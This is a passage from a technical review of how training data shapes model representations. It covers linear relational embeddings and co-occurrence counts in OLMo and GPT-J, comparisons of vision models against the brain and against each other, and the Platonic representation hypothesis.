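This map is a linear relational embedding (LRE). The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are the same for every subject, so the same map must take Miles Davis to the trumpet and Cat Stevens to the guitar.

A linear probe learns its weights from labelled examples, whereas $W$ comes from the language model's own computation. Let $F$ be the function by which the model gets from $s$ to $o$. Its Jacobian $J$ is a table of how much each number in $o$ changes when each number in $s$ changes slightly. The researchers calculated it for eight example subjects and averaged:

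$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\big(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\big)$$

For a toy version with two examples, let $s$ and $o$ be single numbers and let $F(s) = s^2$. At $s = 1$ and $s = 3$ the slopes are 2 and 6, so $W = 4$, and $b$ is the average of −1 and −9, or −5. For a new subject at $s = 2$, the map gives 3 and the true value is 4. At $s = 10$ it gives 35 instead of 100. If $F$ were a straight line, the map would be exact everywhere. An LRE therefore works only if the model gets from subject to object in nearly the same linear way for the whole relation. (In practice $W$ underestimates the size of the changes, so researchers multiply it by a constant.)

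Two scores measure how well an LRE works. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the LRE and the full model predict the same next token. Causality tests whether the map also works backwards. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, the researchers take the vector $o'$ that the model produces for a guitarist and calculate the change

$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

They add this to Davis's vector and let the model continue. Causality is the share of these edits that change the answer as intended. Merullo and colleagues mostly relied on causality, because a model early in training may give the same answer to almost every question, which makes faithfulness easy to achieve.

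### Two trillion tokens of co-occurrences

They used 25 factual relations from the collection that Hernandez and colleagues built, including capitals, company headquarters and people's mothers. These contain 10,488 different subjects and objects. They dropped one relation, the continents of landmarks, from the analysis because 74% of its answers were Antarctica.

The main models were OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, whose developers published the training text in the order it was used. The researchers searched about two trillion tokens for the 10,488 terms and counted every time a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence. This gave them a count for each of eight checkpoints, the first after 41 billion tokens. They could not reconstruct the batches for a third model, GPT-J, so they counted pairs that appeared in the same document in its corpus, the Pile.

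In OLMo-7B, the average number of times a relation's subject-object pairs co-occurred in the training text had a correlation of 0.82 with the relation's causality. The correlation was 0.66 for subject frequency and 0.59 for object frequency. Merullo and colleagues call a relation nearly perfectly linear if its causality is above 0.9. Relations consistently reached this level when their pairs co-occurred an average of about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B's training text, 2,000 times in GPT-J's and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B's.

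Counts rise throughout training, and causality usually does too, so the two would correlate over time even if neither affected the other. Comparing relations at the same checkpoint avoids this problem. Relations that had passed the threshold after 41 billion tokens were very likely to have good LREs by then, while rarer relations took longer to develop them or never did.

The threshold applies to the average count across a relation, so it doesn't show that a particular fact needs 1,000 mentions. In a relation with ten pairs, one pair could appear 9,100 times and the other nine 100 times each, and the average would still be 1,000. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports a similarly uneven distribution for countries in the corpus of a later OLMo model, where a few names appear very often and most appear far less.

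The threshold isn't a minimum for relations either. The paper's abstract says that linear representations form "consistently (but not exclusively)" above the threshold, which allows for linear relations below it. The conclusion claims that frequencies below the threshold will not yield LREs, but the results don't support this.

### Star constellations

OLMo-7B names a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time when the prompt includes five examples, but causality for this relation is only 44%. The low causality fits the frequency account, since a star and its constellation appear together only about 21 times on average in the full corpus. The high accuracy is surprising and shows that a model can answer questions about a relation without a good LRE for it.

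The stars' names may explain this. In "rho01 Cnc", for example, "Cnc" is the standard abbreviation for the constellation Cancer, so a model could infer the constellation from the name even if its corpus hardly mentions the star. The low count may also partly reflect the choice of name, since astronomers usually call this star 55 Cancri and a search for "rho01 Cnc" would miss those mentions.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found that a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, associates the same name most strongly with "machining", "CNC" and "manufacturing", because CNC also stands for computerised numerical control. If the subject's vector mostly represents machine tools, a linear map will not easily recover a constellation from it.

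Star constellations look far more linear on a different measure. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted the map by regression and measured how much closer it brought the subject's vector to the direction of the object's vector. Star constellations scored 0.92, almost the same as the countries of landmarks (0.94) and well above company CEOs (0.62), possibly because there are only 88 constellations. If their vectors are similar, the map's output can be close to all of them without being closest to the right one.

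### Estimating a corpus from a model

If frequent facts have more linear representations, measuring the representations might reveal something about a corpus that a developer keeps private. Merullo and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to try to predict how often an object such as "The Beatles" occurs in the training text. One version received only the language model's accuracy on a fact and the probability it gave the right answer. The other also received faithfulness, causality and related LRE scores. They tested both versions on relations not used to fit them, and counted a prediction as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count.

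About 70% of the predictions for OLMo-7B were correct with the LRE scores, but without them the method barely beat guessing the average. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 8 with the scores and 67 without them. The most useful score was a strict form of causality, which counts an edit only if the new answer becomes the model's top prediction.

The researchers then fitted the random forest on one model and tested it on another trained on a different corpus. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

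| Information used | Objects, tested on GPT-J | Objects, tested on OLMo | Pairs, tested on GPT-J | Pairs, tested on OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRE scores | 65 | 49 | 76 | 68 |
| Answer probability and accuracy | 42 | 41 | 66 | 60 |
| Average count only | 31 | 41 | 57 | 67 |

The LRE scores helped most in predicting object counts for GPT-J. For OLMo, they beat guessing the average by 8 points, a small gain given that each of these figures has a reported spread of 12 points or more. For subject–object pairs, the LRE scores beat the average by 19 points on GPT-J but by only 1 point on OLMo, and Merullo and colleagues describe the method as barely better than the baseline for pairs. Most pair counts are close to the average, so guessing the average does well.

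Individual estimates can be very wrong. From the fact that Arcturus is in Boötes, the method estimated that "Boötes" appears 974,550 times in GPT-J's corpus, which is 346 times the true count of 2,817. "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times, but the method estimated 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when the subject was Prince Harry. Its estimate for "Australia" was off by a factor of only 1.2, probably because several of the relations used for fitting also involved countries. At present the method can give a rough idea of how common familiar kinds of term are, but it can't establish whether a particular name was in the corpus.

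### Other explanations for the correlation

Co-occurrence may predict linearity without causing it, because frequent facts differ from rare ones in other ways. Relations may instead become linear as the model learns them. In OLMo-7B, causality scores correlated with accuracy at 0.74, and the two differed by an average of no more than 11 percentage points by the end of training. More frequent facts are also easier to learn, so frequency, accuracy and linearity rise together.

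How linearly a model represents a relation predicts how well it generalises after fine-tuning, even after controlling for the model's accuracy on that relation. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) gave each answer to a known relation an arbitrary label, such as "crab" for Europe. They fine-tuned a model to say "crab" for Paris and some other European places, then tested it on places it hadn't been fine-tuned on, such as Munich. Models generalised better on relations whose answers a linear probe could read from the model before fine-tuning, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 across 70 relations in each of eleven models. The correlations were still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for accuracy, subject frequency and the size of the relation.

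The kind of relation also affects the scores. Rohweder and colleagues found that an LRE matched OLMo 3 on 92% of landmarks when the answer was a continent, but on only 7% of people when the answer was their father. There are only a few possible continents, but hundreds of possible fathers. When the question was where someone had studied, the model's next token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, and an LRE could match that token without representing which university. Rare names are also more ambiguous. For the actor Barry Sobel, the model's associations seemed to be those of the rabbi Henry Sobel. An LRE can fail here because the subject's vector represents the wrong person, even if the relation itself is linear.

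Rohweder and colleagues also came closest to repeating the frequency result. Their counts covered the three training mixes of OLMo 3.

| What was counted | Causality in OLMo-7B (Merullo and colleagues) | Faithfulness in OLMo 3 7B (Rohweder and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and object together | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Subject | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Object | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The correlation with co-occurrence was still positive but much weaker, and the object's frequency predicted faithfulness slightly better. The newer study is not a strict replication, because it used another model, 28 partly different relations, faithfulness instead of causality, and counts of whole documents. It also correlated ranks, while the older study correlated the values themselves. Still, if a threshold on co-occurrence were the main cause of linearity, one would expect co-occurrence to be the best of the three predictors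 again.

Rohweder and colleagues conclude that linearity depends largely on how readily a subject evokes the answer. They estimated which words a subject's vector makes more likely after the neutral phrase "is known for", which doesn't name any relation. Relations whose answers ranked high among these words had more faithful LREs, with a correlation of 0.74 in OLMo 3 and 0.43 to 0.69 in six other models. Their conclusion is compatible with an effect of frequency, because training on many passages that mention both France and Paris could make France evoke Paris. They controlled for the number of possible answers and for how common the answer tokens were, but not for how often subjects and answers co-occur, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

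### How the threshold depends on size

The larger OLMo model needed a quarter as many co-occurrences as the smaller one, which suggests that larger models need fewer examples. But GPT-J needed twice as many co-occurrences as OLMo-7B, despite having almost as many parameters. GPT-J was also trained on a different corpus, and its co-occurrences were counted differently. Three models are too few to tell which of these differences matters, and Merullo and colleagues say only that size may affect the threshold.

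Training models of several sizes on the same text would be a better test. For *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models with 170 million, 600 million and 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia. Larger models were better at recalling facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, but hardly any better with rarer facts. This was a test of recall, so measuring causality in the same models would be a useful next step.

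Gottesman and colleagues also counted mentions more carefully. Their program allows for "the team" meaning the Buffalo Bills, and for "Buffalo" meaning either the team or the city. Counts of exact names, like those used for the thresholds, miss indirect mentions. Even with better counts, frequency did not fully explain which facts a model had learned. The largest model learned some facts that appeared ten times or fewer within a stretch of training, and forgot some that appeared over a thousand times.

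A threshold from one corpus may also fail in a larger one. *Hubble* (2025) studies dilution, in which models memorise a repeated text less well if the rest of the corpus is larger. However, the OLMo threshold seemed to hold throughout training, even though a pair that has appeared 1,000 times in 41 billion tokens is about fifty times more frequent than one that has appeared 1,000 times in two trillion. Memorising a text and representing a relation linearly may depend on frequency in different ways, or dilution may matter only between separately trained models.

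### Adding and removing facts

Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't make causal claims without retraining, but full retraining isn't always necessary. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) describe a method that repeats only part of training. They choose facts that a model knew at some checkpoint, find the documents from the preceding stretch of training that mention both the subject and object of a fact, and edit or replace them. They then return to the earlier checkpoint, repeat that stretch with the altered documents, and compare the resulting model with the original.

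Their results support a link between co-occurrence and factual recall, but the documents their searches found did not fully explain what the model had learned. The method also leaves training before the earlier checkpoint unchanged, so a model may already know some of what the researchers later remove. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) avoids this problem by adding passages about invented people and places during training. According to Merullo and colleagues, it shows that repeated exposure helps a model retain facts.

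These experiments test recall, and the star constellations show that a model can recall facts without representing the relation linearly. A direct test would combine the two approaches by breaking up the pairs of one relation in the training text, so that their average count falls below the threshold, while keeping every name as frequent as before. If causality fell much more than it did after equally large edits to unrelated text, co-occurrence would be a cause of linearity. If causality stayed high, other text would probably contain the same information, as happened when Karkada and colleagues deleted the associations between months.

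Even if a fact's frequency has a clear effect, a linear representation of its subject also requires a network that can change that representation. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained small transformers on artificial facts. When training could adjust the vectors for the subjects, a linear map for each relation recovered the answers from those vectors almost perfectly. When the researchers fixed the vectors at random values, the same kind of map did no better than chance, and the model had to store any facts it memorised in its other weights.

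## Comparisons of vision models matched on architecture, objective or data

Counts from a training corpus can link one statistic of the data to one property of a model, but they can't show how much the data matters compared with architecture or objective. To estimate that, researchers compare vision models that differ in all three. The most important factor was the training images in some studies, the objective in some and the architecture in others. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies measured and which models they included.

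### Predicting brain responses from a network

*A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell et al., 2024) compared 224 models by how well each predicts activity in the human visual system. People viewed images in a brain scanner, and each network processed the same images. The study fitted a linear regression to predict the brain's responses from the network's activations. It also used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which involves no fitting. RSA measures how differently the network responds to each pair of images, does the same for the brain, and correlates the two sets of differences.

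When Conwell and colleagues held other factors constant, convolutional networks and transformers predicted brain activity almost equally well, as did models trained only on images and models trained to match images with text. Differences in training images had the largest and most consistent effect.

Many models also scored about equally high even though their representations clearly differed, and Conwell and colleagues suggest that the standard methods may be too flexible. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) supports this. The best models in that study included CLIP with a convolutional network, CLIP with a transformer, and V-JEPA 2, a family of models trained without labels. With linear regression, the best models predicted one person's brain at least as well as another person's brain did, which makes it hard to tell good models apart with this method.

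The effect of training images also depends on which image sets are compared. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Mahner, Roth and colleagues, 2026) reused most of Conwell's collection of models. The collection's training sets include ImageNet, the larger ImageNet-21k, YFCC's Flickr images, and Taskonomy, a much narrower set of building interiors. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, models trained on Taskonomy predicted the brain worse than all the others. Narrow sets such as Taskonomy could account for much of the effect that Conwell and colleagues found. Comparing only models trained on broad sets, such as ImageNet and YFCC, would show how much of the effect remains.

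Taskonomy's low brain scores may come partly from its training tasks as well as its narrow range of images. Each of its 25 networks learned a different task, such as removing noise or recognising objects, with the same architecture and images. Mahner and colleagues broke each model's representation into 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension recurred in other models. The Taskonomy networks scored low on this measure as a group, but those trained to recognise objects or scenes scored higher than the rest. The type of task explained about 60% of the variation within the group. If the tasks also lower brain scores, comparing these networks with ImageNet classifiers would overstate the effect of the images.

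### Training DINOv3 on photographs, satellite images and cells

Researchers can match models more closely by training new ones than by collecting finished ones. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) trained eight versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns without labels. Five versions, with 21 million to about 7 billion parameters, learned from 1.7 billion images, mostly everyday photographs from the web. The other three had 300 million parameters and learned from 10 million images each. One learned from a sample of the same everyday photographs, one from satellite images, and one from microscope images of cells.

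The researchers used two sets of brain recordings. One was functional MRI (fMRI), which locates brain activity, from eight people who each viewed 10,000 natural scenes. The other was magnetoencephalography (MEG), which tracks the timing of brain activity, from four people who viewed 22,500 images of objects. The researchers calculated three scores from these recordings.

The encoding score measures how well the network predicts brain activity. If each row of $X$ holds the network's activations for one image and the same row of $Y$ holds the brain's responses, the regression finds the weights $W$ that minimise

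$$\lVert Y - XW\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert_2^2$$

The second term keeps the weights small, which makes the fit less sensitive to noise. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses to images left out of the fit.

The spatial score measures how closely the order of the network's layers matches the order of the brain's visual areas. For each brain region, the researchers found the layer that predicted it best, then correlated the layer's depth with the region's distance from V1, the first visual area of the cortex. The temporal score correlates each layer's depth with the time after the image appeared when that layer best predicted the MEG signal.

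Training raised the largest model's average encoding score from 0.03 to 0.09, and the best-predicted location reached 0.45. During training, early visual areas reached half of their final score sooner than frontal areas. Model size had a smaller effect. Four models ranging from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters scored 0.096, 0.101, 0.105 and 0.107, in order of size. Most of this gain was in higher brain areas.

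Training on any of the three types of image improved all three scores, so even pictures of cells helped the network predict responses to everyday scenes. But the network trained on everyday photographs did best on every score and in every brain region studied. The three networks had the same architecture, objective and number of training images, so the type of image must have caused the difference.

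The reason for this advantage is less clear. The people in the scanner looked at everyday scenes and objects, which resembled the training images of only one of the three networks. Raugel and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they can't separate the effect of colours and textures from the effect of what the pictures show. Recording people's brain activity while they look at satellite images would help explain the advantage. If the network trained on satellite images then did best, the advantage would reflect a match between training and test images more than any general similarity to the brain.

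Raugel and colleagues conclude that model size, amount of training and image type each affect brain similarity independently and also interact. But they trained only the 300-million-parameter model on all three types of image, so the experiment can't show whether image type matters more for larger models. They also didn't vary the objective or the basic architecture. They checked seven other models, including convolutional networks, both trained and untrained. The trained models had similar scores, while the untrained ones varied more, probably because of their architectures. This fits Conwell's finding that architecture makes little difference among trained models.

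### Similarities that carry over to other images

Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared networks with one another instead of with the brain. They asked whether two networks that are similar on one set of images are also similar on another. They took 64 vision models and 23 sets of test images, from pets and flowers to satellite views and tissue samples, and calculated CKA for every pair of models on every set. For two image sets $A$ and $B$, the consistency of a group of models is the correlation

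$$\rho_{AB} = \mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{CKA}_A(f,g),\; \mathrm{CKA}_B(f,g)\big)$$

taken over all pairs of models $f$ and $g$ in the group. Suppose three pairs have CKA scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on pets, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 on satellite images. The consistency is 1, because the pairs keep their order and relative spacing, even though two of the scores fell.

Consistency averaged 0.76 over all models and pairs of image sets. Self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels or captions, were the most consistent group, while supervised models, which learn to predict labels, were less consistent. Pairing a supervised model with an image-text model such as CLIP gave the lowest consistency. Transformers and convolutional networks did not differ significantly, and model size had a modest effect.

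The models' objectives were closely tied to their training data. Every model trained on billions of images was an image-text model, every model trained on ImageNet-21k was supervised, and no image-text model had trained on either version of ImageNet. The low consistency between supervised and image-text models could therefore be due to differences in their data. The contrast between supervised and self-supervised models is more convincing because 21 of the 30 supervised models and 16 of the 20 self-supervised ones had trained on the same ImageNet images.

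Ciernik and colleagues chose six models that combined two architectures with three objectives and compared each with the larger groups. Consistency was again highest with the self-supervised group. This comparison controls for architecture and size but not for training images, because the image-text models were still trained on different data from the ResNets.

Another possible cause of the result, which Ciernik and colleagues mention, is the variety of self-supervised objectives. These include solving jigsaw puzzles, predicting rotations and filling in hidden patches, so some pairs of self-supervised models may be very similar and others very different. A correlation is more likely to stay high when the similarity scores are spread out. If every pair scores between 0.80 and 0.85, a change of 0.03 can reverse their order, but the same change has little effect when scores range from 0.2 to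 0.9.

They found little effect of training data, but they had left out models trained on specialised or synthetic images. In another test, they compared four convolutional architectures, each trained once on ImageNet and once on Places. The networks trained on Places were more consistent, so training images did matter when one set was narrower. However, each correlation was calculated from only six points, because four networks make six pairs.

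### Architecture families and the Triangle of Similarity

Sirikova and Chan (2026), in *The Triangle of Similarity*, call architecture family the primary predictor of similarity. They make three kinds of comparison: how two networks represent the same images, how similar their outputs or weights are, and how they change when the smallest weights are deleted. The claim about architecture comes from the first kind. They showed each network 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and compared the representations using CKA and Procrustes analysis, which finds the rotation that best aligns two sets of vectors. The transformers formed one cluster of similar models, and the convolutional networks formed a looser one.

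Training data was not matched across the two families. All the convolutional networks were ResNets trained on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, or left with random weights. The transformers included CLIP, DINOv2 and other models trained on large web collections. One of them, the image network of the vision-language model LLaVA, is a version of CLIP. The low similarity between a ResNet-50 and DINOv2 could therefore come from architecture, data or objective.

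The transformer cluster is better evidence for an effect of architecture. It included small transformers trained to classify ImageNet images, and these were similar to CLIP and DINOv2 despite their different data and objectives. But the study included no convolutional network trained on captioned web images. Ciernik and colleagues included two such networks, one of them CLIP's ResNet-50, among 24 convolutional networks and 40 transformers. In two-dimensional plots of similarity between all their models, the clusters mostly followed the objective, with no obvious grouping by architecture. They judged this by eye, which is imprecise, but it suggests that the clear division in the smaller study depends partly on which models it included.

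The measure also affects which factor seems to matter. Wu and colleagues found a rough division between convolutional networks and transformers when they used RSA alone. They then analyzed the same trained models by combining several measures, using a method that strengthens links between models when different measures agree on them. This time, self-supervised ResNets were closer to self-supervised transformers than to supervised ResNets. Masked autoencoders were an exception and grouped with two newer architectures, ConvNeXt and Swin.

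These findings are compatible with Conwell's, because a convolutional network and a transformer can predict the brain equally well while representing images very differently. Linear regression also hides some differences between networks, because it can rescale and recombine their features to fit the brain. In Wu and colleagues' comparison of model families, linear prediction separated the families less clearly than CKA did (2.09 against 3.91). This flexibility can't fully explain Conwell and colleagues' findings, though, because they also used RSA, which involves no fitting.

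### How the choice of datasets changes the verdict

The studies also differed in the range of training images they compared.

| Study | Outcome measured | Training images | Most important factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conwell and colleagues | Prediction of brain responses | Broad sets and some narrow ones | Training images |
| Raugel and colleagues | Three kinds of brain similarity | Everyday photographs, satellite images, cells | None singled out |
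| Ciernik and colleagues | Consistency of CKA across test sets | Broad sets in the main analysis | Objective |
| Sirikova and Chan | CKA and Procrustes similarity | Different for the two families | Architecture |
| Wu and colleagues | Several similarity measures, combined | ImageNet only | Objective, in some groups |

A comparison can make data look like the most important factor just by including a wider range of datasets. In this invented example, each number is a network's score for predicting brain responses.

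| Training images | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Photo collection A | 50 | 44 |
| Photo collection B | 48 | 42 |
| Satellite images | 30 | 24 |

Suppose a researcher tests only the two photo collections. Changing the architecture changes the score by 6 points, and changing the collection changes it by 2. Architecture then accounts for 90% of the variance among the four scores and training data for 10%. Adding the satellite images leaves the original four networks unchanged, and the gap between the architectures is still 6 points for every dataset. But the average for satellite images is 18 points below the average for collection B, so data now accounts for 90% of the variance and architecture for 10%.

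With collection A alone, architecture would account for all of the variance. Any study restricted to ImageNet-trained models, such as Wu and colleagues' study, therefore can't measure the effect of data. Mahner and colleagues also compared architectures, using 64 models trained to classify ImageNet images. They found that architecture had no significant effect on how widely a model's dimensions were shared, but given the uncertainty, it could still explain as much as 29% of the variation.

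The share of variance attributed to architecture depends just as much on which architectures are compared. ResNets and vision transformers can both use the arrangement of an image's parts. Adding networks like BagNet, which can only use small patches separately, could make architecture look more important. The size of a change in points is therefore more informative than a share of the variance, provided that researchers specify what they changed. A statement such as "replacing everyday photographs with satellite images lowers the score by 18 points" stays true when someone adds another dataset.

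### Different test images, different rankings

A similarity score also depends on the images used to measure it. Ciernik and colleagues found, for example, that supervised models were very similar to one another on photographs of pets but much less so on ImageNet. On datasets covering a single subject, such as flowers, accurate models nearly always had similar representations, while on ImageNet many pairs of accurate models had quite different ones. These findings contradict one of Sirikova and Chan's reasons for using CIFAR-10, which was that measures such as CKA are relatively insensitive to the kind of input. Claims that better models converge on one representation therefore need testing on more than one kind of image.

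*Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) proposes a reason for such differences. When test images cover many categories, any two competent classifiers will place dogs near dogs and cars near cars. This raises CKA even if the networks differ in which dogs they represent as similar. In the paper's experiments, the models with the lowest capacity had the highest CKA, perhaps because they had little room to represent anything beyond the categories. Using only images of dogs removed the broad categories and revealed differences between architectures. A study with varied test images may therefore miss an effect of architecture that a study of dog breeds would find.

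Ordinary photographs can also hide differences between models because some features occur together in natural images, as *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) points out. If one network recognises elephants by their outline and another by their skin, both will group the same photographs together. Only the second would group the cat with elephant skin from the texture experiments with the elephants.

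Test images also affect comparisons with the brain. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* (2022) reports how much of the variation in brain responses models captured, after allowing for measurement noise. In a high-level visual area, models trained with labels captured 87% of this variation for images of objects in different orientations, but only 28% for a set of inanimate objects. Models trained without labels captured 94% and 32%. Changing the images shifted the results by about 60 percentage points, while changing the training method shifted them by 4 to 7.

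Two networks may also agree more about inputs common in their training data. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more about frequent English words than rare ones. The results fitted an error that shrinks with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word 100 times as common has about a tenth of the error. Common words may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as how many meanings they have, so frequency may not be the only cause. If the same holds for images, testing on everyday photographs would make networks trained on everyday photographs look more alike.

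### Untrained networks and early visual areas

*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports that training makes little difference to how closely a convolutional network matches early visual cortex, but matters for higher visual areas. In recordings from macaque V1, the untrained network was the closest match.

*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) found a similar result for human V1 and concluded that architecture is the main source of similarity in early vision. But the networks were trained on CIFAR-10 images 32 pixels wide and tested on images 224 pixels wide. *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026) later tested the effect of this mismatch. With 224-pixel images, standard training lowered the similarity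 to V1 from 0.053 to 0.023. With 32-pixel images, training left the score almost unchanged. The apparent harm from training therefore came from the size of the test images. Training still did not improve the match, so any similarity to V1 in these small networks was there before training.

Raugel and colleagues, by contrast, found that DINOv3's match to V1 depended on the type of training image. Architecture may explain the difference. A convolutional network applies small local filters from the start, while a transformer has to learn much of this local processing from images. According to *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026), earlier work found that untrained convolutional networks match visual cortex far better than untrained vision transformers. Wang and Ponce (2025), in *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, discuss another study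 in which structure alone helped explain the match between brains and models. If this explanation is right, training images should affect the match to V1 more in transformers than in convolutional networks. Researchers could test this by training both kinds of network on everyday photographs and on satellite images, then comparing how much each one's ability to predict V1 changes.

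## Whether shared web data explains the similarity of large models

Large models often represent the same inputs in similar ways, even when their architectures and objectives differ. Some of this similarity also appears between models trained on images and models trained on text. The models may be similar because they all represent the same world or, more mundanely, because they all learned from the same web data.

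### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues argue that large models are similar because they learn about the same world. Their Platonic representation hypothesis is that neural networks with different objectives, training data and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only shadows on a wall. On this view, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and a capable enough model learns about the things that cast them.

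To test this, the researchers grouped 78 vision models by how well each did on a standard set of visual tasks, then measured how often the models in a group agreed on the nearest neighbours of photographs from Places. Groups that did better on the tasks also agreed more. The researchers then compared vision models with language models by giving pictures from Wikipedia to the vision models and the captions to the language models. They again used the mutual nearest-neighbour score, here with ten neighbours. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with vision models.

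The highest of these scores was 0.16, so on average the two models agreed on fewer than two neighbours in ten. Chance agreement among the 1,024 pairs would be about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. Training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that work for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation. Networks also tend toward simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with size. More training examples narrow the choice of representations just as more tasks do, so they expect models trained on internet-scale data to have few left. This argument is about the amount and variety of data, and doesn't cover what happens if every model learns the same biases from the internet.

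### Examples, selection and the world

Training sets can resemble each other for several reasons. Two models may have trained on the same photographs or web pages. They may have trained on different ones that people selected in similar ways, since people photograph and write about some things far more than others. Or almost any large record of the world may have similar statistics, no matter how people gathered it.

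People's choices about what to record can create an association in data that doesn't exist in the world. For example, if beaches and sunsets coincided only as often as chance predicts, but people especially liked to photograph them together, the two would be associated in photographs.

| Moment | Number in the world | Share photographed | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach at sunset | 100 | 50% | 50 |
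| Beach without a sunset | 900 | 2% | 18 |
| Sunset without a beach | 900 | 2% | 18 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 1% | 81 |

Of the 167 photographs, 68 show a beach and 68 show a sunset, so about 28 would show both by chance. In fact 50 do, 1.8 times as many. If people also like to write about beaches at sunset, a language model will learn the same association from text that an image model learns from the photographs. The two models will then share an association that exists in holiday albums but not in this imaginary world, although they have no training example in common.

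Huh and colleagues offer a proof of convergence for an idealised world, but it doesn't rule out this kind of agreement. In their model, the world is a series of events, and each event produces one image, one sentence or some other observation. A contrastive learner has to judge whether two observations $x_a$ and $x_b$ occurred close together in time. The best such learner gives them vectors that satisfy

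$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = K_{\mathrm{PMI}}(x_a, x_b) + c$$

where $K_{\mathrm{PMI}}$ is their pointwise mutual information, the measure of association from the theory of word vectors, and $c$ is a constant. If every event matches exactly one image and one sentence, two images have the same association as the two matching sentences, because both equal the association between the underlying events. An image learner and a text learner therefore arrive at the same inner products, up to a constant.

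*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but calls the Platonic interpretation unmotivated. It notes that the shared table of associations depends on the assumption that observations match events one to one, which means that every event gets recorded. If people instead record only some events, and photographers and writers choose the same ones, the proof still works for the recorded events. The two learners still converge, but on the associations among things that people record.

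Huh and colleagues also give a real example, in which the layout of colours computed from neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 roughly matches the layout taken from language models, and both resemble human judgements of colour. Human selection probably matters less here than for beaches, because neighbouring pixels mostly have similar colours in any photograph of a smooth surface. Repeating the count on satellite or microscope images would test this.

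In all of these explanations, the world affects a model only through its training data. They differ on why different training sets have similar statistics, and on whether the statistics would still be similar if someone collected the data differently.

### Why more web-trained models do not help

Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo draw on overlapping sources, including Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The collections of captioned images used to train CLIP and similar models also overlap. Two such models share training examples, human choices about what the data includes, and the world the data describes, so any of these could explain their similarity. Comparing more of these models wouldn't separate the explanations, because each new pair would share all three.

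The increase in similarity with capability doesn't settle the question either. A more capable model usually captures the statistics of its training data better, so a model trained on web data gets closer to the web's statistics whether or not they match the world's.

Alignment also depends on the test inputs, as Bangachev and colleagues point out, and people selected those too. Wikipedia captions cover things that people thought worth illustrating, and many language models have probably trained on them. If models' representations were similar only for things that people often record, a test using these captions would not reveal it.

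Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a related problem from philosophy. If an animal's internal state occurs when it sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light, the correlation alone doesn't settle whether the state represents dogs or "dogs, or horses in poor light". Similarly, if two networks group the same pictures together, their agreement doesn't settle whether the group represents dogs or the sort of picture that people take of dogs. Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence is compatible with a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. They suggest studying what a model does with its representations, which could help distinguish these possibilities. For example, a model that still recognised a dog from an angle no photographer would choose would have learned more than how people usually photograph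 dogs.

### Image and text models with few examples in common

*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for thinking that shared training data can't fully explain why large models are similar. The study compared the representations of 25 vision transformers and 19 language models by direction instead of position. For example, it tested whether the step from one picture's representation to another's points the same way in two models.

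They reduced each representation to 500 dimensions and rescaled it so that all directions varied equally. Next they fitted a rotation from one model to the other on 10,000 matched items. On 10,000 new items, the score was the average of

$$\cos(a_i - a_j,\; b_i - b_j)$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two models' vectors for item $i$ after rotation. They did this for photographs with captions, and again for whole concepts, using the average vector for each.

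| Models compared | Single photographs or captions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Two vision models | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Two language models | 0.73 | 0.91 |
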